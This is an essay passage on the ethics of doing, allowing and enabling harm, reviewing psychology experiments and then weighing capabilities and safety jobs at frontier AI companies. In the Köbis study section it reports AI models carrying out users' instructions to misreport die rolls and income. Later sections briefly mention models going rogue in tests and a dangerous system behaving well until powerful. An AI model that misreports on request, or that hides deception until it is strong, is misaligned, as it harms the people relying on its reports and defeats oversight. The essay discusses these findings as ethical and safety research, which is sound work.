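In the first experiment, people had to classify John's conduct as either doing or allowing harm. The second experiment added the option "enabling harm". In the third, people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

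| Story | "Doing", with two options | "Doing" / "allowing" / "enabling", with three options | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, John knew | 83% | 80% / 7% / 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, John innocent | 57% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 4.87 |
| Stand by, John knew | 10% | 3% / 77% / 20% | 4.27 |
| Stand by, John innocent | 7% | 3% / 80% / 17% | 2.63 |
| Remove, John knew | 63% | 33% / 30% / 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, John innocent | 20% | 13% / 23% / 63% | 2.50 |
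| Block, John knew | 60% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 6.00 |
| Block, John innocent | 40% | 7% / 17% / 77% | 2.60 |

With two options, people disagreed much more about removing the rock than about standing by. Barry and colleagues conclude that people recognise a third category. Earlier work gives this conclusion some support. Phillip Wolff showed people simulations of a boat and a bank of fans. People said the fans "caused" the boat to reach a marker if it had been heading elsewhere, but "enabled" it to do so if it was already on its way.

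The evidence that people put removing a barrier in this third category is weaker. When John knew what he was doing, 11 of the 30 participants chose "enabling", 10 chose "doing" and 9 chose "allowing", which is about what random answers would produce. More than half chose "enabling" for the innocent push, although John removed nothing in that case. Perhaps they used the word for any involvement that sounded less blameworthy, which would fit the findings of Cushman and colleagues.

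People also rated how much compensation John owed. When he knew, they thought he owed almost as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and considerably less for standing by. When he was innocent, they thought he owed no more for removing the rock than for standing by, but still a good deal for pushing the cart. In their view, he owed slightly more for pushing it innocently than for knowingly letting it hit Tom. Barry and colleagues didn't test that difference, but it fits the Minnesota court's decision to make the steamship's blameless owners pay.

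With only thirty people per version, these experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference between pushing and removing. Participants also answered questions only about repair, whereas Barry and Øverland's ranking concerns how much someone should give up to avoid causing the harm. People might answer that question differently.

### Harm through another person

In 2002 Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron suggested that omission bias is partly a preference for indirect over direct harm. They argued that people have this preference even when both harms result from actions. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw describe a related finding from 1981. As Hart and Honoré would have expected, people put less blame on the first person in a chain if the last person voluntarily did something immoral that led straight to the harm.

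Neeru Paharia and colleagues studied the same effect in 2009. In one of their stories, a drug company sells a cancer drug for $3 a pill and hardly makes a profit. It can raise the price to $9, or sell the rights to a smaller company, which will raise the price to $15. People who read about only one of these choices judged the company more harshly for raising the price than for selling the rights. People who compared both choices judged the sale at least as harshly.

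The sale led to a higher price, so the people who compared the two may simply have noticed that it did more harm. In further experiments, Paharia and colleagues found that people still judged the indirect route more leniently when the first person knew what the intermediary would do and used him for that reason. When people thought more carefully, indirectness mattered only to the extent that it suggested the first person had less knowledge or control, which is close to Blomberg's view of Stringer.

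These experiments compared the same person acting directly and indirectly. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues instead compared different participants in a single disaster. They gave 144 people a story based on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in which one company made all the decisions about installing a faulty rig, another installed it and a third owned it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average blame was 79 for the company that made the decisions, 61 for the installer and 46 for the owner. These add up to 186, so people weren't dividing a fixed amount of blame. Philosophers also warn against treating blame as a fixed amount to be divided.

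But the company that made the decisions had also failed to activate the rig's fail-safe, which was supposed to prevent spills. Participants may have blamed the company more for that failure than for making the decisions.

People usually blame a decision-maker for a bad side effect of a decision but don't praise him for an equally foreseeable good one. In their second experiment, Gantman and colleagues found this pattern for people who made decisions but not for those who carried them out, and they got the same result when they repeated the experiment. They infer that people judge implementers less in moral terms. Even if people do think this way, that doesn't justify excusing implementers, because an engineer who installs a rig may know as well as his client that it is dangerous.

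Judgments can also depend on how things turn out. Gantman and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Schein, Jackson and Gray about a risky investment. When the investment failed, participants mainly blamed the chief executive who had chosen it. When it succeeded, they divided the praise more evenly between the executive and the people who had given advice and carried out the plan. The other employees had the same roles either way, so role alone can't explain the difference.

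### When the intermediary is manipulated

Phillips and Shaw asked whether one person's intentions affect how much people blame someone else. In their first study, 78 people read about hungry workers who raid a village and kill innocent people after their government destroys food supplies. In one version the government had planned the raid, and in the other it destroyed the food by accident. The workers knew nothing of the plan, so their situation was the same in both versions. Participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid, with an average rating of 4.35, compared with 5.32 when it destroyed the food by accident.

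A second study, with 334 people, used scenarios that differed less. The government always wanted the workers to attack a particular village, and the workers attacked either that village or another. People blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the intended village (3.89) than the other one (4.27). Phillips and Shaw think this is because people see the government as controlling the workers when events match its plan. A third study supported this explanation.

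Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which features of manipulation reduce the manipulated person's responsibility. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, after excluding another 121 to 202 from each experiment for reasons such as failing comprehension questions. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a drug into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he jumps up and knocks over a table to kill a man called Cedric. In the comparison version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than let the coffee scald him.

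Murray and Lombrozo combined ratings of moral responsibility, blame, free will and causation into one score from 1 to 7. Across all the stories in the first experiment, the second person's average was 3.52 if someone had manipulated him in this way and 5.74 if an animal or object had set things off. They then tested the differences one at a time:

- It made no significant difference whether the first cause was a human being, whether he acted intentionally, or whether he merely foresaw the second person's reaction.
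- If he intended that reaction, the second person's score fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53.
- If he also intended the death, it fell from 5.44 to 4.87, provided that the second person intended the death too.
- If he bypassed the second person's normal reasoning, for example with a drug, it fell from 5.42 to 3.63, again when both intended the death.

So people excuse an intermediary mainly when somebody has interfered with how he makes decisions. This fits the common view that a person is responsible for his conduct only if he controls it through reasons.

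The scores for the first person bear on the autonomy doctrine. Suppose the tourist uses no drug, but drops a nut because he knows the businessman will react by killing Cedric. In the last experiment, people in the tourist's position scored 5.90 for responsibility if the second person intended the death and 6.10 if he only foresaw it, so the second person's intention hardly reduced the first person's responsibility. The second person scored 5.42 when he intended the death, so participants were willing to hold both men highly responsible.

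This seems to favour Blomberg over Hart and Honoré. It isn't a perfect test, though, because the tourist has put the businessman under pressure with the hot coffee, and the doctrine makes an exception for such pressure.

### Cheating through a machine

People may also behave worse when they can act indirectly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to roll a die in private ten times and report the results (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). Participants earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

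The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report their own rolls or to have a machine do it. Some of those using a machine wrote rules for what it should report for each roll. Others trained it by choosing a set of examples that was honest, sometimes dishonest or always dishonest. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, let those in the machine groups report for themselves instead. About half chose the machine, and the figures below for that study's machine groups cover only them.

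| How people reported | Honest | 95% confidence interval, first study | 95% confidence interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Explicit rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choosing training examples | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Setting a goal | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected honesty to fall so much when people gave a machine explicit rules, since telling it to report every roll of one as a six seems as blatant as lying yourself. People cheated much more when they used vaguer methods. The researchers think this is because those methods let people get the machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do.

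The fact that the agent was a machine may not have been the main reason people cheated. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents, and there was no evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more. In a fourth, about declaring income for tax, people instructing an AI intended it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for people instructing a human, a small but statistically significant difference.

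The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the rates may be different now. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions, but this is hard to do for every possible task.

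These results show that indirectness can make people more comfortable cheating, but not that it makes cheating less wrong. Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" because he hopes the machine will lie has the same aim as someone who lies himself. The human agents' refusals are also relevant to Kadish's point that harm is less likely if it needs a second person's action. If the intermediary nearly always does as it is told, giving it a dishonest instruction is almost as likely to cause harm as cheating directly.

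### Do the judgments track anything that matters?

People could all judge indirect harm more leniently and all be wrong. Their reactions to cases still matter because defenders of constraints rely heavily on them. If those reactions depend on something morally irrelevant, they are poor evidence for a moral distinction. Philosophers call this reasoning a debunking argument.

One version starts from an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in the early 1980s. They asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The first group, of 152 people, had these options:

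- **A:** 200 people will be saved.
- **B:** There is a one in three chance that all 600 will be saved and a two in three chance that nobody will.

In this group, 72% chose A. The second group, of 155 people, chose between C and D. Under C, which is the same as A, 400 people will die. Under D, which is the same as B, there is a one in three chance that nobody will die and a two in three chance that all 600 will. In the second group, 78% chose D.

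Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. Calling the survivors "saved" makes participants compare the results with everyone dying, so 200 survivors look like a gain. Saying that people "will die" makes participants compare the results with everyone living, so 400 deaths look like a loss.

Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong have used this result to challenge the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Killing someone looks like imposing a loss, while letting him die looks like failing to provide a gain. Perhaps people object more to driving over the man on the road than to leaving him behind for the same reason that they chose A and then D. If so, their reactions would have nothing to do with doing harm as such, and describing the cases differently might change those reactions.

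Kamm replies with a case in which everybody faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for protection against poisonous snakes, which will reach the town in a few hours and kill anyone unprotected. She can get there in time only by driving over a healthy person blocking the road. All six are healthy now and stand to lose their lives, but it still seems wrong to kill one to save five. A critic could answer that the protection sounds like a gain, so the wording may still be affecting our judgment. An experiment could test this.

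Kamm also thinks that redescribing a case can't change whether someone does harm. Except where a harm is overdetermined, the right comparison is between what happens and what would happen if the agent didn't intervene. However we describe the case, the man on the road will live if the driver stops and die if she drives on.

Colombo objects that Kamm's confidence depends on already accepting a particular account of the distinction. In the case of the firefighter who takes back his own net, for example, the result depends on when we imagine him absent. Colombo still thinks our intuitions may be reliable in ordinary cases, even if wording affects borderline ones. In a 2024 paper, Colombo treats the distinction as a useful rule of thumb for identifying people who are especially responsible for a harm, though it is less reliable in strange or sketchily described cases.

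Barry and colleagues' results partly support this. Most people agreed about the knowing push and about standing by, but not about removing the rock. But the share who called the push "doing harm" fell from 83% to 57% when John was innocent. If John's innocence can change people's answers that much in a case as simple as a push, their classifications may not be very reliable even in ordinary cases.

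Another debunking argument concerns physical contact and distance. In 2009 Joshua Greene and colleagues asked people about killing a man on a footbridge to stop a trolley from hitting five others. About three in ten approved of pushing him off, but about six in ten approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. The distance to the switch made little difference, so people seemed to react more to muscular force than to distance. Whether someone used muscular force would be hard to defend as a moral distinction. But pushing the man and using the switch are both ways of doing harm, so this result doesn't show that the difference between doing and allowing harm is an illusion.

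In better tests, researchers would ask people what is permissible as well as who is to blame. They could present Foot's two jeep cases, describe the deaths as lives lost to half the participants and as lives not saved to the other half, and ask how many people must need rescuing before the driver may go ahead. If the usual answers were 2 for leaving the man behind and 100 for driving over him (invented figures), whatever the wording, this would support Quinn and Kamm. The results would support the debunkers if the wording affected the answers far more than the driver's role did.

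Other changes would also help to separate the two sides:

| Change to the experiment | Result that would favour a real moral difference | Result that would favour debunking |
|---|---|---|
| People compare both cases side by side | They still judge them differently, and can say why | They withdraw the difference |
| Both people have the same knowledge, motive and odds of success | The difference remains | The difference disappears |
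| A switch replaces the push | People still object more to killing than to letting die | They object no more to killing by switch than to letting die |
| Someone takes the victim's net instead of his own | People object more to taking the victim's | Ownership makes no difference |

Paharia and colleagues found that people who compared direct harm with harm through an intermediary stopped preferring the indirect route, which supports the view that the preference is a mistake. Omission bias seems more robust. Spranca, Minsk and Baron's participants read both endings of the tennis story, and many still thought it worse to recommend the dressing than to say nothing. They weren't simply failing to notice that both endings had the same result, though they may still have been wrong, since people can hold on to a mistake after thinking about it.

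## AI researchers: capabilities work, safety work and employment

Few people who work on AI want their work to hurt anyone, and most are several steps away from any harm it might lead to. They differ in what they are trying to do, how much they know and what would happen without them. A capabilities researcher helps build more powerful models. A safety researcher may work at a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable systems) or elsewhere, such as at a university or nonprofit. Some people understand the danger but say nothing.

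| Position | Intention | Foresight | Who comes between them and the harm | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher | Usually to build something useful or discover something | Can foresee the kinds of harm, but rarely who will suffer it | Managers who release the model, users, perhaps the AI system itself | Often high, though a very good researcher speeds up the work |
| Safety researcher inside a company | To reduce risk | Often the best, because of access to unreleased models | The same, plus colleagues who decide how to use the safety methods | Depends on whether the next candidate cares as much about safety |
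| Safety researcher outside | To reduce risk | Good about general dangers, worse about unreleased models | Companies that choose whether to adopt the work, then the same people | Often lower, because these employers usually pay less |
| Informed person who stays silent | Usually to avoid trouble | May be as good as anyone's | Everyone who might have acted on a warning | High if others are giving the same warning, low if nobody else knows |

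These are typical cases, and individuals can differ from them. One capabilities researcher at Anthropic has said publicly that the job makes human extinction less likely overall, but gives a 25% chance that it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake. That researcher has the same aim as a safety researcher, but if the work turns out to be a mistake, the researcher can't claim that nobody could have known.

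80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind have expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Ignorance of these risks is therefore a poor excuse for most people who work there.

Someone who stays silent allows harm, at most, and how much blame he deserves depends on what he would lose by speaking and whether anyone would listen. If he used to work on the models himself, he is closer to the woman with the poisoned teapot, because he may be letting his own earlier work do harm. Some former employees have had a financial reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or even mention the agreements.

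### Can safety work increase the risk?

A safety researcher who means well can make things worse. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers they like. This makes models easier to control, so many researchers count it as safety work. But customers will also pay more for a model that does what they ask. *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper by Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, notes that such techniques have arguably been crucial to AI's commercial success. That success attracts investment, which pays for more powerful models. 80,000 Hours accepts this but guesses that a lot of safety research still reduces risk overall, though people disagree sharply about which research does.

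Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work can be dangerous even if it prevents accidents. Suppose you are watching a rock climber and are certain that she will fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to help her climb higher. If you refuse, she will soon fall and break a few bones. If you give her the chalk, she will fall from higher up and may die. So you shouldn't give it to her. They think the same reasoning applies to AI:

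1. AI will at some point cause a disaster, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first causes a disaster, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. If we do safety work, we should expect AI to be more powerful when the first disaster happens.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

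It follows that we shouldn't do safety work. They present this as a puzzle whose conclusion most people will find implausible, and they invite readers to say which premise is false. They don't think the argument counts against sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time.

Some invented numbers show how much the argument needs. Suppose that without safety work the first disaster would kill 10,000 people, and that with safety work it would come later and kill a million. Let *q* be the chance that safety work prevents disaster altogether. Let *r* be the chance that, after the smaller disaster, companies carry on and the larger one happens anyway. The expected deaths are:

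- with safety work: (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000
- without it: 10,000 + *r* × 1,000,000

Safety work saves lives if *q* + *r* is greater than 0.99. If the smaller disaster would certainly end dangerous AI, *r* is 0, and safety work would need more than a 99% chance of complete success. If companies would probably carry on, so that *r* is 0.8, it would need more than a 19% chance.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for thinking *q* is low. Safety measures depend on people, who make mistakes. Near-perfect safety requires great precision, while almost any careless use of a powerful system can do damage. And if we use AI to improve safety, its power to harm us may at times exceed its power to protect us, and one such period is enough for disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can keep ever more powerful systems safe forever, but weaker reasons to be certain that everyone will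 fail.

They also discuss what happens after the first disaster. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then be bigger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but point out that AI disasters may not be independent like this, since a small one may lead people to take precautions against a large one. They may be right, but the case against safety work then depends on a prediction about how governments and companies would react, which nobody can make with much confidence.

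Their argument is also harder to apply to one researcher than to the whole field. If a researcher withholds her chalk, somebody else will probably give the climber some. And some safety measures limit the damage as well as postponing it. Cappelen and colleagues admit that fixing handles to the rock might be a great idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell. A system that detects a misbehaving model and shuts it down may be more like a handle than like chalk.

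### Using accidents to win a ban

Hawthorne makes a related argument with Herman Cappelen and Simon Goldstein in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI: scientists never manage to build extremely powerful systems, the world bans them, the systems' goals don't lead them to harm us, or we can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals do. They think that if a ban is our best hope, we should use AI accidents to win support for it. Sterri and Skjelbred explain that the public is unlikely to support a ban before it has seen AI do harm, so people who prevent small accidents could make a ban less likely.

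Sterri and Skjelbred find this worry compelling but object to relying on accidents. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and a very large one might come too late. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer had to.

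Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about jobs lost to automation to build support for a ban. They suggest that people worried about AI might even support faster automation for a while, since workers are more likely to unite if the losses come quickly. They grant that this is "ethically dubious" but think it is less so than relying on accidents, because people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines.

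Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never suggested causing accidents, only making good use of those that happen. They also doubt that unrest over jobs would lead to a lasting global ban. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, and angry workers in America have little influence over policy in China.

They deny that their strategy allows accidents in the morally relevant sense. They think someone typically allows an accident in this sense if we would ordinarily expect him to help and he knows he could have prevented it. By this standard, a campaigner who waits for an accident and then demands a ban doesn't allow it, but a safety researcher inside a company can, because preventing accidents is her job. If she found a flaw and kept quiet, hoping that a small accident would frighten the public, she would be like a bodyguard who pretends to be asleep. She would also be using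 the victims as a means to a ban. If she had instead left safety work to campaign for a ban, she would be neither allowing the accident nor using its victims, even if the same accident followed.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risks of AI. In November 2025 he went to work for Anthropic, to help design the character of its AI model Claude and the written principles for how it should behave. He believed the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought Anthropic itself might play an important part in this, and that everyone who works there should face that possibility.

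He went anyway, partly because he thought he was unusually well suited to the job and that it would matter more as AI systems gained influence. He had written about AI companies from a distance and wanted to see how they worked. He also thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a leading company can set safety standards, study dangerous behaviour in the newest models and tell governments what it finds. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

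But Carlsmith didn't think the choice depended on whether Anthropic did more good than harm. Someone who joins a harmful organisation will normally help it do what it does, so she should expect to do harm too unless her own work counteracts it. Carlsmith thought that some safety researchers do counteract it, even at companies he considered worse than Anthropic. That seems right, and Schindler did so in a much worse organisation. But this is easier to believe of someone whose work is plainly separate from the company's main business, and Claude's character is part of what Anthropic sells.

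Carlsmith himself also raised the objection that the greatest danger may come from AI systems that disobey their written principles, in which case better principles won't help much. He gave this some weight but still thought the work was worth trying.

He doesn't think medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thinks the only possible justification is that somebody else will build it otherwise. He would much prefer an enforced agreement that nobody builds it until we know far more about how to do so safely.

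### "Rivals will build it anyway"

Some critics of the AI companies reject that justification. They think there is a simple rule against building something that might kill everyone, like the rule against murder. They argue that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to work. They also deny that superintelligence is inevitable, since governments could ban the training of the largest models. They compare believing that it is inevitable to the thinking of a general who never takes responsibility for starting a war because he tells himself that war is bound to come.

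Defenders of the more careful companies reply that Bob would normally live if nobody attacked him, whereas AI may kill everyone even if one company stops. They compare such a company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The critics answer that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and nobody has asked the rest of the world. The defenders respond that keeping nuclear weapons risks a catastrophe too, but it doesn't follow that a country should give them up while its enemies keep theirs.

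Neither the murder nor the operation is a very good comparison. Bob's attackers intend his death, whereas extinction would be a side effect that no AI company wants. The point about consent is stronger, since a patient can refuse even an operation that would improve his chances. But he can refuse only for himself, and no policy on AI, including a ban, could have everyone's consent.

Whether the company really improves everyone's chances matters more. On Unruh's view, the constraint against doing harm applies only if an act increases somebody's risk, as judged beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 20% if a careful company stays out of the race and 18% if it joins. Joining lowers everyone's risk, so it wouldn't break the constraint. If the new competition makes the other companies hurry and the risk rises to 21%, everyone has a complaint against the company.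 Nobody can measure these risks, and people who want to join the race have a motive to believe the lower figure.

AI companies might each keep trying to build superintelligence only because the others do. Carlsmith considered this possibility but thought some would continue whatever their rivals did. If so, one company stopping alone might achieve little. But anyone who builds superintelligence only because rivals will do so has a strong reason to support a ban that would stop those rivals too, so this excuse is hard to believe from a company that lobbies against such a ban.

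### Shares in the company

Some people asked Carlsmith why he planned to accept shares in Anthropic. They thought that someone who might conclude that a model was too dangerous to release shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by saying so. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. But he cared about what he could do with the money, such as donating some, helping his family and paying for his own projects. He decided to take the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

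Another Anthropic employee who owned shares said they rarely thought of them when arguing for decisions that would cost the company money. The employee suspected that other pressures, such as colleagues' opinions and the status of the job, caused far more bias. Critics replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and that an employee who knows about both kinds of bias should try to avoid both.

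Colleagues may listen more closely to a researcher who owns shares in the company, because that researcher would also lose money by being cautious. But outsiders are more likely to trust someone who has nothing to gain.

An employee who owns shares in her company can want it to make money without wanting anyone to get hurt, so owning shares doesn't mean she shares a wrongful purpose. The shares matter mainly because they may lead her to overlook warnings. If she overlooks one because acting on it would cost her a great deal of money, not knowing doesn't fully excuse her, since she could have foreseen that the money might affect her judgment.

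### "It depends" and "no"

80,000 Hours thinks that some jobs at frontier AI companies are among the best ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe and that others may be extremely harmful. Its advice, which it last updated substantially in August 2024, depends on three things.

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises against work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that would transform the world. It thinks most jobs at companies developing such AI do this, including many in sales, fundraising and operations. Training larger models probably contributes the most, while fine-tuning a finished model or building products with it contributes less. Safety research, or protecting models from theft, may be worth doing even at an irresponsible company.

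Applicants should look at how an AI company spends its money, not just at what it says about safety. Its staff may sincerely praise its plans, but their praise is weaker evidence than it seems because people who believed in those plans were more likely to take a job there.

The applicant should understand the risks, think for herself and be able to leave. That means having savings, and friends whose income doesn't depend on the company.

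80,000 Hours also makes exceptions to its rule of thumb. If AI research slowed while computer chips kept improving, later progress might be more sudden and leave less time to adapt. A responsible company that moved quickly might also keep more reckless ones out of the field.

It is more wary of an argument from one of its anonymous advisers, who recommended spending some time on capabilities research to learn from it. The adviser reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the effort. But even a tiny share of a very large risk can amount to several expected deaths, and what the researcher learns would have to do enough good to justify them.

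Some people in the AI safety movement think engineers should never work at a frontier AI company. They believe these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that nobody knows how to make such AI safe. In their view, most safety research there either helps the company build bigger models or gives it an excuse to do so.

They don't think an employee can expect to change the company from inside, because competition works against such changes. They are also sceptical about taking a job to raise the alarm if something goes wrong. Companies may show their most important secrets only to senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, so she may wait too long for better evidence. There may never be a single event that outsiders would recognise as proof of danger. These are good reasons not to take a job just to become a whistleblower, but they don't show that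 an employee's safety research is useless.

The critics also answer the applicant who says "better me than someone who cares less". She has to believe that she would improve safety more than the next candidate would, without improving the company's models any more. That can be true of someone with unusual skills, but it is convenient to believe. She must also think that she couldn't do more good elsewhere, for instance by working on regulation, which the critics think people give up on far too easily.

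The two OpenAI employees' warnings reportedly changed nothing, which gives the critics some support. But if everyone who worried about safety refused to work at these companies, fewer people would be inside to notice such problems. Refusing without exception makes most sense for capabilities jobs. For safety jobs, 80,000 Hours seems right that whether to refuse depends on what the employee would do.

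### Leaving and speaking out

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme to build an atomic bomb. He joined because he feared Germany would build one first and hoped an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using it. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and he left. The remaining scientists finished the bomb without him, and the United States dropped two on Japan the following August. Rotblat later campaigned against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

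Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany might build the bomb anyway, and he left when he no longer believed it would. Many of his colleagues had shared this fear, but hardly any left when the danger passed. Some may have found other good reasons to stay, such as ending the war sooner. But people don't always stay on a project for the reason they joined it, so a researcher who joins an AI company because of its rivals should know what news about those rivals would make her leave.

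A researcher can also protest without leaving. In July 2026, employees of AI companies issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". People who speak out while still employed keep their access to information and their influence over colleagues, and nobody can easily say that they don't understand the technology. But they also keep contributing to what they are protesting.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, so he was giving up capabilities research. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that others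 had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but that this time important people still at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

Researchers who agree with Coxon and stay in their jobs aren't necessarily being inconsistent. A safety researcher may think that the race is dangerous and that her work makes it less so. A capabilities researcher who agrees with him would find it harder to justify staying, and would need something like Carlsmith's argument about rivals.

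The following month David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also resigned. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes his essay for *The Atlantic*. He said his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that OpenAI wasn't taking enough care as it hurried from one launch to the next. He cited its failure to stop its AI from going rogue during tests. He thought AI companies should be run more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

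If Robinson's work was reducing risk, his resignation had a downside that Coxon's didn't, because OpenAI lost someone who was trying to make it safer. Leaving a safety job is therefore harder to justify by its results, unless the work wasn't helping or the public warning does more good. Public warnings may already have done some good. Business Standard reports that, as more employees raised the alarm, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced models and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed his plan. This is modest evidence that accidents and warnings can lead to restraint, although a call to slow down is much weaker than a ban.

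Resigning also doesn't undo a person's past contributions, since a company can go on using Coxon's research after he has left. If people have special obligations to reduce dangers they wrongly helped to create, as Unruh thinks, then a capabilities researcher whose past work was wrong may owe more than a quiet resignation. Public warnings and safety research are two ways to meet that obligation.

### One researcher with an offer

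Nadia designs tests that reveal when an AI model is deceiving people. A frontier AI company offers her a job testing its newest models. She wants to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which she puts at 10%. She could do similar work at a nonprofit for less money. The table lists each feature of her role, what it suggests about whether she should accept, and a fact that would change the verdict.

| Feature of her role | If the job is as described | What would change the verdict |
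|---|---|---|
| Doing or allowing harm | She tests dangerous models but doesn't make them more capable | The company uses her results to train models that are more capable, or better at hiding deception |
| Removing a barrier | She adds a barrier | The company uses her tests as a reason to drop a stronger safeguard |
| Other people's choices | Managers decide what to release, but she is still responsible for harm she can foresee contributing to | She learns that they release models that fail her tests |
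| Complicity | She doesn't share a wrongful purpose | She helps to reassure the public about a model she thinks is unsafe |
| Replaceability | Accepting does good if she would do the job better than the next candidate | The next candidate is just as good |
| Many contributors | She must justify what she adds, however many colleagues she has | Her tests increase sales so much that they add more risk than they remove |
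| Foresight and luck | She should be judged by what she could have known, not by how things turn out | She avoids finding out bad news |

If the job is as described, she may accept it on most of the views discussed so far. A consequentialist will approve if she would do more good there than elsewhere. Someone who believes in a constraint against doing harm can also approve, because she isn't building the dangerous system and is trying to make it safer.

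Kutz's view is the most likely to implicate Nadia. If building superintelligence is wrong, and testing the models is part of building it, then she intentionally takes part in a wrong, whatever difference she makes. A navigator who joined the Dresden raid to steer the bombs away from hospitals would still have taken part in the raid. He might have been justified, but he would have had to answer for his part, and Nadia might have to answer for hers. Someone like George, who had built his life around opposing such work, would also have a reason to refuse that she may not have.

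The nonprofit could still be the better choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points at the company, where her replacement would lower it by 0.01. At the nonprofit she would lower it by 0.015, and nobody else would take that job. If she joins the company, the total reduction is 0.02 points. If she joins the nonprofit, it is 0.025, because her replacement does the company's tests and adds 0.01 to her 0.015. If the company's job would otherwise stay empty, the company is the better choice, because the total would be 0.02 points if she worked there and 0.015 if she joined the nonprofit. Two people who agree about everything in the table could therefore give her different advice because they disagree about who else has applied.

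Suppose she joins the company, and a year later a model fails her tests and the managers release it anyway. The managers are to blame if the release is reckless. But the views that allowed her to accept the job no longer clearly allow her to carry on as before. Her tests didn't stop the release, and the company may be using them to make the model look safer than it is. She is also one of very few people who know the result, so she can't assume that someone else will give a warning.

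A researcher who finds evidence of danger in her company's work should probably object internally first, since her managers may have misunderstood the result or may know something she doesn't. If they ignore her and the danger is serious, she has a strong reason to warn a regulator or the public, even if she would lose her job. If she resigns without telling anyone, she stops contributing to the danger but leaves others unwarned. It would help if she had decided before taking the job, when she had no salary or shares to lose, which results would make her speak out or leave.
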